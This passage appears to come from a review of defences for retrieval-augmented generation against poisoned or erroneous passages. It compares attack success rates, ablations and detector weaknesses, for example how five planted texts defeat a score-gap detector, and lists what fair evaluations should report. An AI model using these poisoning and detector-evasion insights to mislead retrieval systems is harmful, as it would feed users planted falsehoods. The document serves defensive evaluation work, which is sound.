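Irrelevant passages are much easier to resist than false ones. In *BELIEFRAG*, Pu (2026) built a controller that scores the evidence after every search and then decides whether to answer, search again, check the passages or stop. When irrelevant text replaced 80% of the passages, its accuracy was 87%, three points lower than on clean passages. When the passages supported a wrong answer, the system repeated that answer on 25% of questions and gave the correct one on 30%. Competing methods repeated the wrong answer on 35% to 41%. Testing a system with only irrelevant text therefore reveals little about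 how well it resists plausible errors.

These rates are mostly lower than those of *PoisonedRAG* or CorruptRAG, as expected when nobody has designed the text to mislead, though the models and measures differ too much for an exact comparison. An operator cannot assume that a defence against planted text also covers ordinary errors. Filters such as GuardRAG look for groups of similar passages, so they would miss a single mistyped year on one page.

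### Whether the gains add up

Two checks are worth more than one if they catch different failures, or if one repairs damage done by the other. GuardRAG provides a case of the second kind. Jiao and colleagues tested its wider retrieval and its filter separately on HotpotQA, with three planted passages per question:

| Version | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five passages, no filter | 76% | 22% |
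| Ten passages, no filter | 74% | 26% |
| Five passages, filter | 8% | 60% |
| Ten passages, filter | 3% | 86% |

Wider retrieval alone raised accuracy by 4 points and the filter alone by 38, but together they raised it by 64. The filter blocks the attack almost alone, but removing three passages out of five leaves little evidence to answer from. Wider retrieval supplies more.

Pu found the same dependence between steps in BeliefRAG. On questions that require several facts, the full system was right 68% of the time. Leaving out correction, leaving out verification, or removing weak passages without replacing them each lowered accuracy to 63%. Since the drop was the same each time, the steps depend on one another and their separate contributions cannot be added.

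RAGDefender's two stages also did far better together in testing, with an attack success rate of 5%, against 34% and 52% when each was used alone. This comparison overstates the benefit of combining them, because Kim and colleagues tested the second stage alone with the number of passages to remove fixed at half of those retrieved. There were six planted passages for every honest one, so removing only half must leave some of the attacker's texts in place.

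The benchmark suggests that combining a passage filter with the generator's memory also helps. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG both use the generator's memory, but TrustRAG, which filters the passages first, let through far fewer wrong-answer attacks. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. Still, a filter and the generator's memory are unlikely to fail for the same reason, so there is more reason to combine them than to combine two filters of the same kind.

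Combining signals helps less when they measure similar things. BeliefRAG tracks six signals about the evidence, including how sufficient and reliable it is and how much it conflicts. Pu measured how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best single signal, uncertainty, scored 0.761, and all six together scored 0.816. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, about 1.6 independent signals as good as uncertainty would match the combined score. Several of the six respond to the same problem, such as a missing fact, and many of their inputs come from a single language model call.

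The checks can also fail together. BeliefRAG decides when to answer using a calibrated score based on the same measurements. Its ranking of answers scored 0.775 on Wikipedia passages but 0.651 on extracts from web pages. Rebalancing the signals or moving a threshold would not fix this, because the measurements themselves were less informative on the web extracts.

A filter may protect one retriever less well than another. Kim and colleagues added RAGDefender to three existing RAG designs and planted six malicious passages for each honest one. Average attack success fell from 64% to 13% in Self-RAG and from 74% to 19% in REPLUG, but only from 90% to 62% in BlendedRAG, which mixes several kinds of search. Thornton recommends combining hybrid retrieval with monitoring. That may well be sensible, but an operator would need to test the two together.

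All these combinations work on the passages that the retriever returned, so they don't show whether a curated graph or a record of origins would catch attacks that such filters miss.

### What a fair test reports

One failed attack in the benchmark shows how much defences themselves can reduce accuracy. Phantom, a trigger-based attack, almost never got its text retrieved on Natural Questions, and the undefended system answered 99% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 82% with TrustRAG and 84% with RobustRAG. RobustRAG also refused 14% of the questions. The scoring counts those refusals as successes for the attacker, but the defence itself probably caused them, since the attacker's text had probably not reached the generator.

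Changing the number of planted texts can reverse a result, so testing a detector with only one number can mislead. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for a large gap between the passages' retrieval scores, with its threshold set to give false alarms on about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted text and none of 96 with five. One planted text scores well above the genuine passages, but five take all the retrieved places, leaving no genuine passages to create a gap.

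A comparison of defences therefore needs at least the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | Correct answers to the same questions, with and without the defence |
| Refusals | Their share on clean and on poisoned passages, separate from wrong answers |
| Changes caused by the defence | Target answers prevented and introduced, question by question |
| Scoring | The exact rule, and how often people agree with it |
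| The attacker's budget | Results for one planted text, for several, and for a majority of those retrieved |
| Adaptive attacks | What the attacker knew, what feedback they had and how many attempts they made |
| Dependence among sources | Whether honest and planted passages are copies, rewordings or separate accounts |
| Cost | Added time, model calls and money per question |

When two checks offer similar protection, speed can decide between them. RAGDefender makes no calls to a language model and took an average of 0.8 seconds per question, compared with 9.6 seconds for RobustRAG in the same test.

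Sample size limits all these comparisons, because many of the tests use about 100 questions. If five attacks out of 100 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, so a defence at 5% is not clearly better than one at 8%. The simpler attack failed in all 50 attempts against Thornton's hybrid retriever, but its true success rate could still be up to about 7%. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, each group of ten questions also shared the same planted passages, so 100 questions provide less information than 100 separate attacks would.
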